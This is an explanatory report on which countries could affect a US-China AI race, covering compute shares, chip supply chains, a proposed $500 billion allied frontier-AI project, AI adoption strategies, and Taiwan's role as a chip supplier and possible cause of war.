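# Which countries would matter in an AI race between the United States and China

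## What is a great-power AI race, and what makes a third country matter in it?

A great-power AI race is a contest in which powerful states try to get ahead of one another in artificial intelligence, partly because each fears what the other could do with a lead. Today the phrase nearly always means the United States and China. Companies in those two countries build almost all frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the AI world as bipolar. But both countries rely on others. American companies design the leading AI chips, but factories in Taiwan make most of them, using machines from the Netherlands and memory from South Korea. So a country without a leading model may still be able to speed up or slow down one of the leaders.

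American officials talk about the race openly. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as people do. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI Action Plan and wrote in it that "the United States and its allies" must win. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) highlights that line, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

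### What would winning mean?

Wins what, though? There are at least three answers in circulation, and a third country's prospects look quite different under each.

In the commercial answer, the winner sells models, chips and computing services to everyone else and, like an oil exporter, gains income and influence from their dependence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, as saying that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". China competes hard commercially. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that China may already be years ahead in deploying AI in factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. Chinese companies also give away many of their best models as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

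For third countries, the stakes in a commercial race are prices, jobs and dependence. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) argues that a mid-sized economy would then need little more than a good source of revenue, because it could buy what it does not build. It could also hedge, roughly as India does, by keeping useful ties with both rivals to avoid depending wholly on either. A government that picks the worse supplier loses money and time, but it can usually switch.

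The outlook for other countries is harsher if advanced AI decides wars, by breaking into an enemy's networks or out-planning its generals, because neither leader will then sell its best systems freely. AI Frontiers expects each to share them only with a trusted circle, much as the United States shares sensitive technology with its closest allies. Any other country will need a patron, which will want something it cannot easily get elsewhere. The patron will also want proof that the country can keep secrets, through hardened data centres, strict export controls (legal limits on selling or giving access to a technology abroad) and well-guarded model weights. A country that offers neither will get outdated systems. Even a country that offers both takes a risk, because the data centre it hosts may become a military target.

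It is not obvious how a slightly better AI model would lead to victory on a battlefield. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why people treat model capabilities as decisive and give less attention to manufacturing, energy, minerals, logistics and alliances. Third countries matter more when these factors are considered, because they supply much of what is needed.

The last answer is that the race is to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, set out the reasoning, which they call the dominance doctrine:

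1. AI systems become able to do most of the work of AI research.
2. Progress then stops depending on human researchers, so whoever is ahead improves faster and the gap widens by itself.
3. The leader uses its AI to develop new weapons and defences, possibly including ones that cancel out a rival's nuclear deterrent.
4. It ends up with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power so large that no other actor could resist its holder.

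Under this account, a third country has to get whatever it wants before the race ends. Afterwards its money, army and alliances would count for very little, and having backed the winner would guarantee nothing beyond the winner's goodwill. A supplier's power to delay one side also becomes far more valuable, because a six-month delay that would lose that side some sales in a commercial race might decide a race to superintelligence. Adherents of Amadori and colleagues' "extinction doctrine" expect that the winner will be unable to control what it has built, in which case third countries would lose along with everyone else.

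Much depends on the second step. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that a lasting, decisive lead is unlikely because Chinese labs tend to trail American ones by only months. But that argument relies on past progress. A believer in the dominance doctrine can accept that the gap has been small and reply that a lead of months is enough once AI does the research. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of such a feedback loop may already be visible in the role that coding agents play in AI engineering. If they are right, the small gap so far is a weaker guide to the future than it looks.

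The US government has changed its view of what the race is for. The Wire China traces a shift from the Biden administration, which reportedly wanted to reach AGI before China, to a Trump administration more concerned with keeping the American-led AI stack pre-eminent. Commercial and military aims can also be combined, with the leader selling access on conditions that help it build a sphere of influence. The most difficult case for other countries is one in which the United States restricts access to its best systems while China supplies slightly weaker ones cheaply. A government must then decide whether access to the best systems is worth siding with the United States, without knowing whether the restricted capabilities will turn out to be essential.

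(The vocabulary has become a trap. In September 2026 Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In American official language the new phrase therefore covers AI in general. Researchers still use "superintelligence" for the far more capable, hypothetical kind.)

### The AI stack

An AI model depends on a series of physical inputs, which people in the field call the AI stack. The bottom layer is minerals such as silicon, copper, gallium and the rare earths, which go into chips, magnets and power equipment. These are often harder to refine than to mine, and China dominates the refining of several. The next layer is energy. A large AI data centre can draw as much electricity as a city, so cheap power and spare grid capacity are valuable.

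Making chips also requires equipment that prints circuits onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial seller of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. A company such as Nvidia designs the processor, a contract manufacturer makes it, and a packaging plant mounts it next to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that the processor needs to run at full speed.

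Data centres hold thousands of these chips. The processing power they provide is called compute, and developers use it to train a model and then continually to run it for users. A data centre can be built in any country with enough electricity and a government that both the chip seller and the customer trust, which is how states with no chip industry come to supply compute.

Models form the layer above the hardware, and the layer above them is applications, the products that use a model in a bank, a hospital or an army. Every layer needs skilled people. According to Segal, China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented ones.

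The number of suppliers varies widely between layers. Many countries can build a data centre, but very few can make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A layer is a chokepoint if it has so few suppliers that withholding its output would delay everyone who depends on it. A country that controls a chokepoint can matter a great deal even if it is otherwise small.

### Great powers and middle powers

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on how to rank states. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual criteria: material and military capability, regional influence, conduct in international institutions, and how a state describes itself. In the ordinary sense, a great power is a state that is strong enough to pursue its interests far beyond its own region and that other states cannot safely ignore.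 Russia is a great power in this sense because of its nuclear arsenal, but only the United States and China are great powers in AI.

"Middle power" is harder to define, and the AI literature has two definitions that produce different lists. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, uses the term for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. A common shorthand is the G20, a group of large economies, minus those two. Schwab and colleagues object that defining the term by wealth leaves out places whose rules matter, such as Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding obligations for AI providers in their sample. They instead count any jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but can affect how companies deploy models through its market, regional influence or regulation. Only eleven of the twenty jurisdictions they studied fall within the G20 definition.

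The definition separates frontier developers from the rest using a threshold from a California law, which is more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) to train a model. France and Canada are borderline cases. Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto both train general-purpose models, but outside estimates put the compute used by both below the threshold. A single training run above it at Mistral would take France off the list, even if nothing else about the country changed.

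I don't think either definition was designed to identify which countries matter in a race. The G20 shorthand leaves out Taiwan, which is not a member. Schwab and colleagues ask who can govern AI, but Taiwan matters because of its factories, whatever its regulators do. It is more useful here to define a middle power loosely, as a state with real economic, technological or military weight that cannot match the United States or China in frontier AI. Even then, knowing that a state is a middle power is little help in working out how it could affect the race.

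### Four ways to matter

A better test is to ask what would change for the two leaders if a given country acted differently. It matters if it can do at least one of these things:

1. Build frontier AI. France comes closest to illustrating this, because Mistral trains its own general-purpose models even though they fall below the frontier line.
2. Supply or withhold something the leaders need. South Korea is home to SK Hynix and Samsung, which make most of the world's HBM.
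3. Tip the balance by choosing a side. India has a huge market and a deep pool of engineers, and it has committed itself to neither rival.
4. Disrupt the race by force, sabotage or cyberattack. Russia has intelligence services and hackers who could steal model weights or damage the infrastructure that AI runs on.

Under this deliberately narrow test, buying a lot of AI or writing good laws about it matters only if it changes what the leaders can build or how far ahead one of them gets. Supplying something is not enough if the buyer can find it elsewhere in a few weeks. Disruption is different because a country can attack another country's part of the AI stack without having a part of its own.

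The importance of each role depends on what the race is for. In a commercial race, undecided countries with large markets matter most, and both leaders court them, partly through groupings such as the US-led Pax Silica and China's WAICO. In a military race or a race to superintelligence, countries that can cause delays by stopping shipments or through physical attacks become more important, and customers become less so.

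### Is there really a race?

Some researchers think the idea of a US-China AI race is a self-interested Western invention. Transformer traces it through a decade of lobbying. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money. One of the officials later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that regulation would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In its submission for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in support of every proposal.

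China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, is about spreading AI through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the research behind Transformer's article, calls the story of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". If he is right, the contest for AGI is mainly among American companies. Spending is consistent with this, as Segal puts American private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, against about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year.

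I find part of this convincing. The absence of AGI from Chinese plans proves little by itself, since a government with a secret programme would leave it out too. But Transformer also notes that Beijing has made no concerted move to pool the country's compute, which a serious state push for AGI would need and which would be much harder to hide. Rendall and colleagues likewise conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

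There is still evidence of a race. A writer in American Affairs who stresses how differently China measures success nonetheless calls Beijing's desire for international AI leadership "beyond dispute". Some Chinese executives talk about AGI, including the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Both governments also now handle AI at the highest level. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. Two months later, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These are steps towards cooperation, but governments don't usually make such agreements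 over a rivalry between private firms.

Governments also set the terms on which the companies compete. Washington decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China. When it relaxed the rules for one of them, the H200, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chipmakers. JPMorganChase's analysts call the contest "fundamentally a two-country race", and that seems right, at least for chips.

In *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) compared how American officials, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose R1 model startled Washington in January 2025. They argue that talk of a race justifies spending and restrictions, which officials then cite as proof of the race. For example, American export controls led Nvidia to make a weaker chip for China, DeepSeek did well with it, and that success became a reason for more controls.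 Chinese state media concluded instead that China must rely on itself.

Even if the race began as a sales pitch, it affects other countries. A Dutch equipment maker still needs a licence to sell to China, and a Gulf state still has to satisfy Washington before it can import advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues also warn that an American sprint for superintelligence might provoke China into joining the race, which it has so far not done.

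## Could any third country build frontier AI of its own?

No third country builds frontier AI today, and none looks able to do so alone within the next few years. A group of rich democracies probably could, for about $500 billion, if they started soon and the US government kept letting them buy American chips. Both conditions are very uncertain, and some people who want these countries to do well think the money would be better spent on other things.

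### How far behind is everyone else?

Compute is the hardest input to get. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, puts 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. These estimates date from October 2026 and are based on customs records. The older, often repeated figures of 75% for the United States and 15% for China come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), whose dataset covered only 10–20% of world capacity.

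Even 18% overstates how much AI compute the rest of the world controls, because it counts chips by location rather than by owner. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and they run data centres in many countries. A chip in a Microsoft data centre in India adds to India's share, but an Indian lab can use it only if Microsoft rents it out. Renting is normal, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use. A third country could rent too, but mostly from American companies.

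China is the second power in AI but has far less compute than the United States. In November 2026 Epoch AI compared Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, and put Horinger at about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates, partly from satellite images of the cooling equipment, that the site cost $6.4 billion and equals 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the usual unit of comparison. Colossus 2 would then equal more than a million. Horinger should reach about 141,000 in early 2028. A comparison of two sites is weak evidence of national totals, since a country can spread its chips over many smaller sites, but China is also behind in its national share of compute.

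Smuggling makes China's total compute uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of that total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

For third countries, the reason China lags, a shortage of AI chips, matters more than the exact gap. Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that could fall to around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if smugglers brought Huawei ten times more usable high-bandwidth memory than it could get at home, it would reach only roughly 11% of Nvidia's output in 2028. If China cannot replace Nvidia after years of trying, a middle power is unlikely to do it soon, so its national AI project will run on chips that Washington can withhold. Japan, for example, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors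 for its project.

The gap looks even wider in private investment. The table shows each country's private investment and the number of notable models it produced in 2025, using figures from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

| Country | Private AI investment, 2025 | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $285.9 billion | 59 |
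| China | $12.4 billion | 35 |
| United Kingdom | $5.9 billion | 1 |
| France | $4.4 billion | 1 |
| Canada | $4.3 billion | 1 |
| India | $4.1 billion | none listed |
| Germany | $3.9 billion | none listed |
| South Korea | $1.8 billion | 8 |
| Japan | $1.1 billion | none listed |

The investment column covers private financing of AI companies, such as venture capital. It omits most state money and what big firms spend out of their own profits. Chinese government guidance funds, which invest public money for both profit and policy, put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. That averages about $8 billion a year, so adding it would still leave China far below the American figure. Infrastructure spending gives a fairer comparison. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) projected that American companies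 would spend over $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025 and China nearly $100 billion, a ratio of about three to one, compared with 23 to one for private investment.

Private investment is also a poor predictor of who builds models. European companies raised $20.9 billion in 2025, more than Chinese ones did, but Stanford's original count had two notable models from Europe and 30 from China. South Korea raised less than Singapore but ranked third in the world by number of notable models.

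That third place needs some care. Epoch AI picks the notable models by hand, for advancing the state of the art, for historical significance or for high citation counts, and Stanford HAI warns that the list is not a census. The first edition, in April 2026, credited the United States with 50 models, China with 30 and South Korea with five. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) now gives 59 and 35 for the two leaders. South Korea's total rose to eight after its science ministry asked Stanford to check again, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026). (The single models for Britain, France and Canada in the table come from the first edition.)

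A count also gives a world-leading model the same weight as a respectable one. Money Today (2026) reported in August that Motif 3, from the Korean company Motif Technology, had scored 47 on the Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests. That was the best result for any model from outside the United States and China. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63, and the company had already built a stronger model, Fable 5.

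Corporate capital spending shows the scale most clearly. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) projected that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would spend more than $700 billion in 2026. By the end of October, the first four alone were planning to spend $720–740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). These totals overstate spending on frontier models because they include non-AI spending, such as Amazon's warehouses, and because much of the AI hardware serves ordinary customers. Some of the money also goes abroad, including $17.5 billion that Microsoft has pledged to India.

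Third countries are less short of researchers than of any other input. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) ranks Britain and Germany third and fourth in AI papers published from 1990 to 2021. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per head. The United States still has the most in total, but Stanford HAI reports that the number moving there has dropped by 89% since 2017. Not every middle power benefits, and South Korea loses more AI talent than it gains, according to Digital Today. Paper counts and headcounts are also weak evidence of who can train a frontier model, because the leading labs no longer publish much of what they know.

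### What would $500 billion buy?

In June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive requiring Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. The government's motive was domestic cybersecurity, and America's allies lost access to the best available AI more or less by accident.

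Within days, Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, worked out what it would cost allied democracies to build a frontier model themselves. His answer was roughly $500 billion over four years:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips, and data centres for them | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to limit opposition at home | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Rented compute and existing state supercomputers, to start at once | $25 billion |
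| Buying out roughly half of the members' existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Electricity, power plants and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| American AI coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

$65 billion is a startling sum for a project with only about 3,150 employees. Most of them would have to come from American labs, partly because they would bring unpublished techniques. The project would pay in cash what those labs pay in shares, and would compensate recruits for the shares they gave up. Some of the arithmetic is imprecise. Leicht budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each, which comes to less than $5 billion over four years. But he offers only orders of magnitude, and the error hardly changes the total.

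The $80 billion to reduce opposition at home would go on electricity subsidies, payments to regions that host data centres, and compensation for people the project harms. Leicht calls it a package of bribes. He also thinks some governments might want to spend much of it anyway.

The project's four-year budget would average $125 billion a year. That is about a sixth of what the four American companies plan to spend in 2026, and less than any one of them plans to spend. By the end of September they had spent over $515 billion, more than the project's entire budget.

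A single lab is a fairer comparison for the project than all of big tech, because those companies run AI for billions of people and the project at first would not. By that standard, Leicht's budget may be too small. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. OpenAI also expects its data centre capacity to reach the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027. Leicht's 3 million chips would draw 5–6 gigawatts, and the project would not have them all until about 2030. He argues that a lab with few customers can put nearly all its compute into research. That helps, but probably not for long if American labs keep growing at close to this rate.

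The project would also need money beyond the $500 billion, and would keep needing it after four years. Leicht thinks that if all went well, the project might deploy a frontier model within two years of its launch, and that the model would stay useful for about three months. American labs pay for the next model with income from the last one, but this project would start without customers. Its governments would have to subsidise it and perhaps push their own companies to buy from it.

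Waiting makes the project more expensive. In an interview with 80,000 Hours that same month, Leicht put the cost of delay at about $100 billion for every six months. On that estimate, the price had reached $600 billion by December 2026. It rises by $200 billion a year, faster than the project would spend, so governments could not solve the problem by saving up first. The price rises partly because the frontier keeps moving, and partly because labs are dividing their research into closed compartments, so each recruit will know less about how the whole model works.

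### Who would join?

Leicht sees the European Union, Canada and Australia as the likely founders. Europe would provide most of the money, Canada would provide researchers, and both Canada and Australia would provide room for data centres. He would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea, but does not expect them to join reliably because they depend on American security guarantees. Norway, Switzerland and New Zealand might cooperate without joining.

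The three doubtful members would be hard to replace. Britain has much of the talent, and South Korea has the high-bandwidth memory. Washington could end the project by refusing it chips, so Leicht proposes that the coalition threaten to withhold what American chipmakers need, including Dutch lithography machines. Without South Korea, the coalition could not threaten to withhold the memory.

Washington could also draw members away one at a time. It might offer Britain large data centre investments and an exemption from export controls, which a British government would find hard to refuse. Leicht therefore wants members to hand over most of their contribution at the start, in a form they cannot take back. Within Europe, Gallo and colleagues found that the most productive countries in AI research collaborate closely with smaller neighbours but not with one another. Public funding is also small,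 with at most €10 billion for the EU's planned AI gigafactories.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is more hopeful. In November 2025 it proposed a multinational frontier AI partnership, citing the particle physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. Both show that European states can share an expensive technical project for decades, but neither had to catch up with rivals who improved their product every few months while relying on components that one of those rivals could cut off.

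Leicht himself thinks the project will not happen, because it would require cautious finance ministries to borrow enormous sums for something they regard as speculative. The blogger guywj, replying in *The Future’s Not Set*, calls the essay the best thing written on the subject but worries that it amounts to a case for doing nothing, since it dismisses anything smaller as self-deception.

### Could a follower stay close for less?

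Staying a few months behind the frontier is much cheaper. A follower can adapt an open-weight model. It can also train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. And it benefits as training methods improve. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open American model that matches xAI's Grok 4 on several tests although it is nearly 90 times smaller.

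China is the best evidence that a follower can nearly catch up. The gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023 to 2.7% by early 2026, despite the huge difference in private investment, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). But China is not a typical follower, because it has about a tenth of the world's AI compute and a huge supply of home-trained researchers. South Korea is a better guide to what a middle power can manage, and its best model was 16 points behind Opus 4.6.

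The very low training costs that Chinese labs report are misleading too. Leicht accepts that the final training run of a 2025 model may have cost only a few million dollars, but the lab also had to pay for the experiments that came before it. Training after the initial run has since become much more expensive, and a lab near the frontier now also needs a lot of compute for its own coding agents.

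Leicht's main argument against following is a dilemma. If the United States keeps its best models to itself, followers cannot query them to distil them, so they fall behind just when they most need a good model. If it keeps selling them, other countries can buy them and don't need to build a substitute. Leicht also doubts that Washington would tolerate a successful follower, because a free model that matched American ones after four months would undercut companies worth a trillion dollars.

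The dilemma holds if access is either open or closed for good, but in the Fable episode access stopped without warning and later came back. A slightly worse model on a country's own computers is worth having for such interruptions, like a backup generator. A government doesn't need to train the model from scratch. Brookings recommends keeping open-weight models as a fallback and notes that good Chinese ones cost almost nothing to obtain, which weakens the commercial case for building another. A fallback would keep hospitals and ministries running through a cut-off, but it would not help much in a military race or a race to superintelligence.

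### Adopting AI instead of building it

Four months before Leicht priced the project, he and Dean Ball, who has advised the White House on AI, argued in *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Leicht still prefers this course. He treats the $500 billion project as what a country would need if America became too unreliable to depend on.

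A country can be far ahead in using a technology it did not create. According to Stanford HAI, 61% of people in Singapore and 54% in the United Arab Emirates use generative AI, compared with 28.3% in the United States, which ranks 24th. These figures count users but don't measure what they achieve, so someone who asks a chatbot for recipes counts as much as an engineer who uses it to redesign a factory.

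Adoption also fits what many middle powers are already good at. An AI system may design a drug, but someone still has to run the trials and build the plant that makes it. Leicht expects European, Japanese and South Korean firms to do well in this kind of work. Brookings makes a similar case for robotics and industrial AI, but warns about competition from China, which installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. It advises middle powers not to compete on price and to focus on areas such as power grids and hospitals, where customers may refuse a Chinese system even if it is cheaper.

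Brookings thinks a serious joint effort in industrial AI would take several hundred billion dollars over several years, not much less than Leicht's project would cost. But the money would buy useful things even if the effort fell short, whereas a frontier project that ends up a year behind has mostly failed.

Adopting AI still leaves a country dependent on its foreign supplier, and a country that has rebuilt its hospitals and factories around American models has more to lose if Washington switches them off. Adoption also gives a country little influence over the race. Singapore's heavy use of AI makes it more productive, but neither the United States nor China would build its next model any later if Singapore stopped. Factories and laboratories can give a country more influence if the two leaders come to depend on what they produce.

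## Why is Taiwan both a supplier and a possible cause of war?

Taiwan makes about 90% of the advanced logic chips that do the calculating in AI data centres, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). American AI companies could not keep growing without these chips, which gives the United States a strong reason to protect Taiwan. This dependence may also give China a reason to attack, because a war would cut off America's supply, and China gets few of the best chips anyway.

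### How an AI chip gets made

An AI processor goes through five stages, and Taiwanese companies do most of the work in the last four.

1. Design. Engineers at a company such as Nvidia plan the circuits on computers. Nvidia has no chip factories, so it sends the plan to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs.
2. Mask-making. The foundry turns the plan into a set of masks, which work like stencils. Each carries the pattern for one layer of the chip.
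3. Fabrication. In a factory that the industry calls a fab, machines use light to print the patterns onto a silicon disc, or wafer. Other machines etch material away or add more, and the cycle repeats layer by layer for several months. The wafer ends up covered in copies of the same circuit, known as dies.
4. Packaging. The dies that work go next to high-bandwidth memory on an interposer, which Deutscher (2026), in *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*, describes as a chip-size network that lets the pieces exchange data. Without this step an AI processor die is useless.
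5. Assembly. Manufacturers test the finished processors and build them into servers.

Foundries label each generation of their manufacturing process in nanometres. A smaller number means a newer generation, but it no longer measures the size of any part of the chip.

TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) makes the masks and dies for nearly all the leading AI processors and packages most of them. Switching from Nvidia to another chip designer doesn't avoid dependence on TSMC. OpenAI went to TSMC for its first in-house chip, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, and AMD's newest AI system depends on at least five other Taiwanese companies. More than 300 chip companies work close together on the island, and the Stimson Center considers this closeness a large part of why the industry is hard to copy.

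### How much of it happens in Taiwan?

TSMC took a record 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4% (Evertiq, *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record*, 2026). These shares cover all chips, including cheap ones for cars and appliances, so they understate TSMC's dominance in AI chips. Taiwan also produces roughly 90% of the world's AI servers, according to its foreign minister, Lin (*Why Taiwan Holds the Key to the U.S.–China AI Superpower Race*, 2026). Lin has an interest in giving a high number, but the minister's figure for advanced chips, over 90%, is close to the Stimson Center's.

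Packaging is a separate bottleneck. TSMC's main packaging method for AI processors is called CoWoS. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) estimates that capacity will reach 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, with a plan to reach 260,000 by 2028. Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) reports industry talk consistent with that growth. Supply is still short enough that chip designers have started looking to Intel and specialist packaging firms.

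TSMC is also building abroad:

| Location | Operating now | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Most of its advanced fabs, including the 2-nanometre ones, and most of its packaging | 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs over the next several years |
| Arizona | One 4-nanometre fab | 12 facilities in all, including packaging plants |
| Japan | A fab for older kinds of chip, such as image sensors | A 3-nanometre fab |
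| Germany | None yet | A fab for car and industrial chips |

TSMC described most of these plans in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The German plant has almost no bearing on AI. The Japanese 3-nanometre fab will matter more because it could make AI processors outside both Taiwan and the United States.

TSMC had committed $265 billion to Arizona by July 2026, and on 4 December its chief executive, C.C. Wei, announced another $100 billion, which would bring the total to $365 billion. EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026) notes that the latest formal statements still list the lower sum. Production lags far behind the investment. The first fab has been in volume production since late 2024, with yields (the share of chips that work) comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix. The second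 should follow in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, an account of TSMC's October earnings call. The third won't start receiving equipment until September 2027, as Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*.

The packaging plants will come even later, with two expected to begin operating by 2028, according to Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026). In *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) point out that until Arizona can do its own packaging, even American-made dies have to be sent across the Pacific to be made into usable processors. They doubt that the United States will gain any meaningful independence from Taiwan before 2030.

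### The silicon shield

Many people in Taiwan and Washington believe that Taiwan's chip factories help to keep the peace, an idea known as the silicon shield. One claim is that China would hurt itself by attacking, because its economy uses Taiwanese chips and the factories would not survive a war in working order. The other is that the United States would have to defend Taiwan to protect its own supply, and that Beijing knows this.

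AI has strengthened the case that Taiwan could cause a war. The Wall Street Journal's *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance* (2026) argues that a country trying to win the AI race cannot let its main rival control the industrial base the race depends on. Goldstein (2026) warns in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* that the dependence on its chips that protects Taiwan could also trap the United States. If American leaders feel they have no choice but to fight for Taiwan's chip factories, Taiwan is safer, but the United States is less free to stay out of a war.

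Taiwan's government is investing in drones rather than relying on chips alone, according to Campbell (2026) in *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield*. David Feith, a former White House official, told a Taipei forum that Taiwan's role in AI is irreplaceable for the foreseeable future. But underinvestment in asymmetric defence, meaning cheap weapons that can inflict heavy losses on a stronger invader, would be a concern, as Fan (2026) reports in *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*.

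### Does China still have enough to lose?

The claim about China was more convincing when both countries could buy the same chips. American export controls now keep most of the best Taiwanese-made processors out of China, so a war would hurt Chinese AI less than American AI. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that this could make Taiwan's chip industry a target rather than a shield. China could benefit just by stopping the chips from reaching American companies, even if it never captured a working fab. A captured fab might not be useful anyway, because the Dutch machine parts and Japanese chemicals it needs would probably stop arriving.

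The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that chips drive Beijing's thinking about Taiwan. China's leaders wanted Taiwan long before large language models existed, and Xi Jinping has tied his legacy to unification. Chinese regulators are also considering a rule to stop firms such as Huawei and Alibaba from using foreign foundries, including TSMC, for their advanced chips. Beijing would be unlikely to reduce its companies' reliance on TSMC's fabs if it were planning a war to seize them.

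That is a good argument against a war to capture the factories, but not against a war to deny them to the United States. It may even strengthen the case for a war of denial, because China would lose less from the factories stopping if it no longer used TSMC.

Still, China would lose a lot in a war over Taiwan. It provided 10–12% of TSMC's revenue in 2022, according to the Taipei Times (2022), and a war would damage much more than the chip trade. This creates a dilemma for American policy, because selling China more Taiwanese-made processors would give it more reason to avoid war but would also help it catch up in AI.

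### Would moving the factories remove the shield?

If the United States protects Taiwan because it needs the island's chip factories, it will have less reason to do so once it has its own. The Taipei Times warned in 2022 that TSMC could expand abroad only so far before Taiwan lost this protection. The worry has grown with American pressure. The Trump administration wants domestic factories to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term. The Stimson Center finds that the administration's forceful approach has reduced Taiwanese people's trust in the United States.

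Stanford APARC's *Semiconductors as a Catalyst for U.S.-Taiwan Cooperation and Commitment* argues instead that cooperation on chips would deepen America's commitment and help deter an attack. The Stimson Center also thinks that huge joint investments could strengthen the shield. This is plausible, but shared investments are a weaker motive than need. They give American companies a reason to care about Taiwan, but they would not make a president risk war with a nuclear power in the way that losing most of the country's AI chips might.

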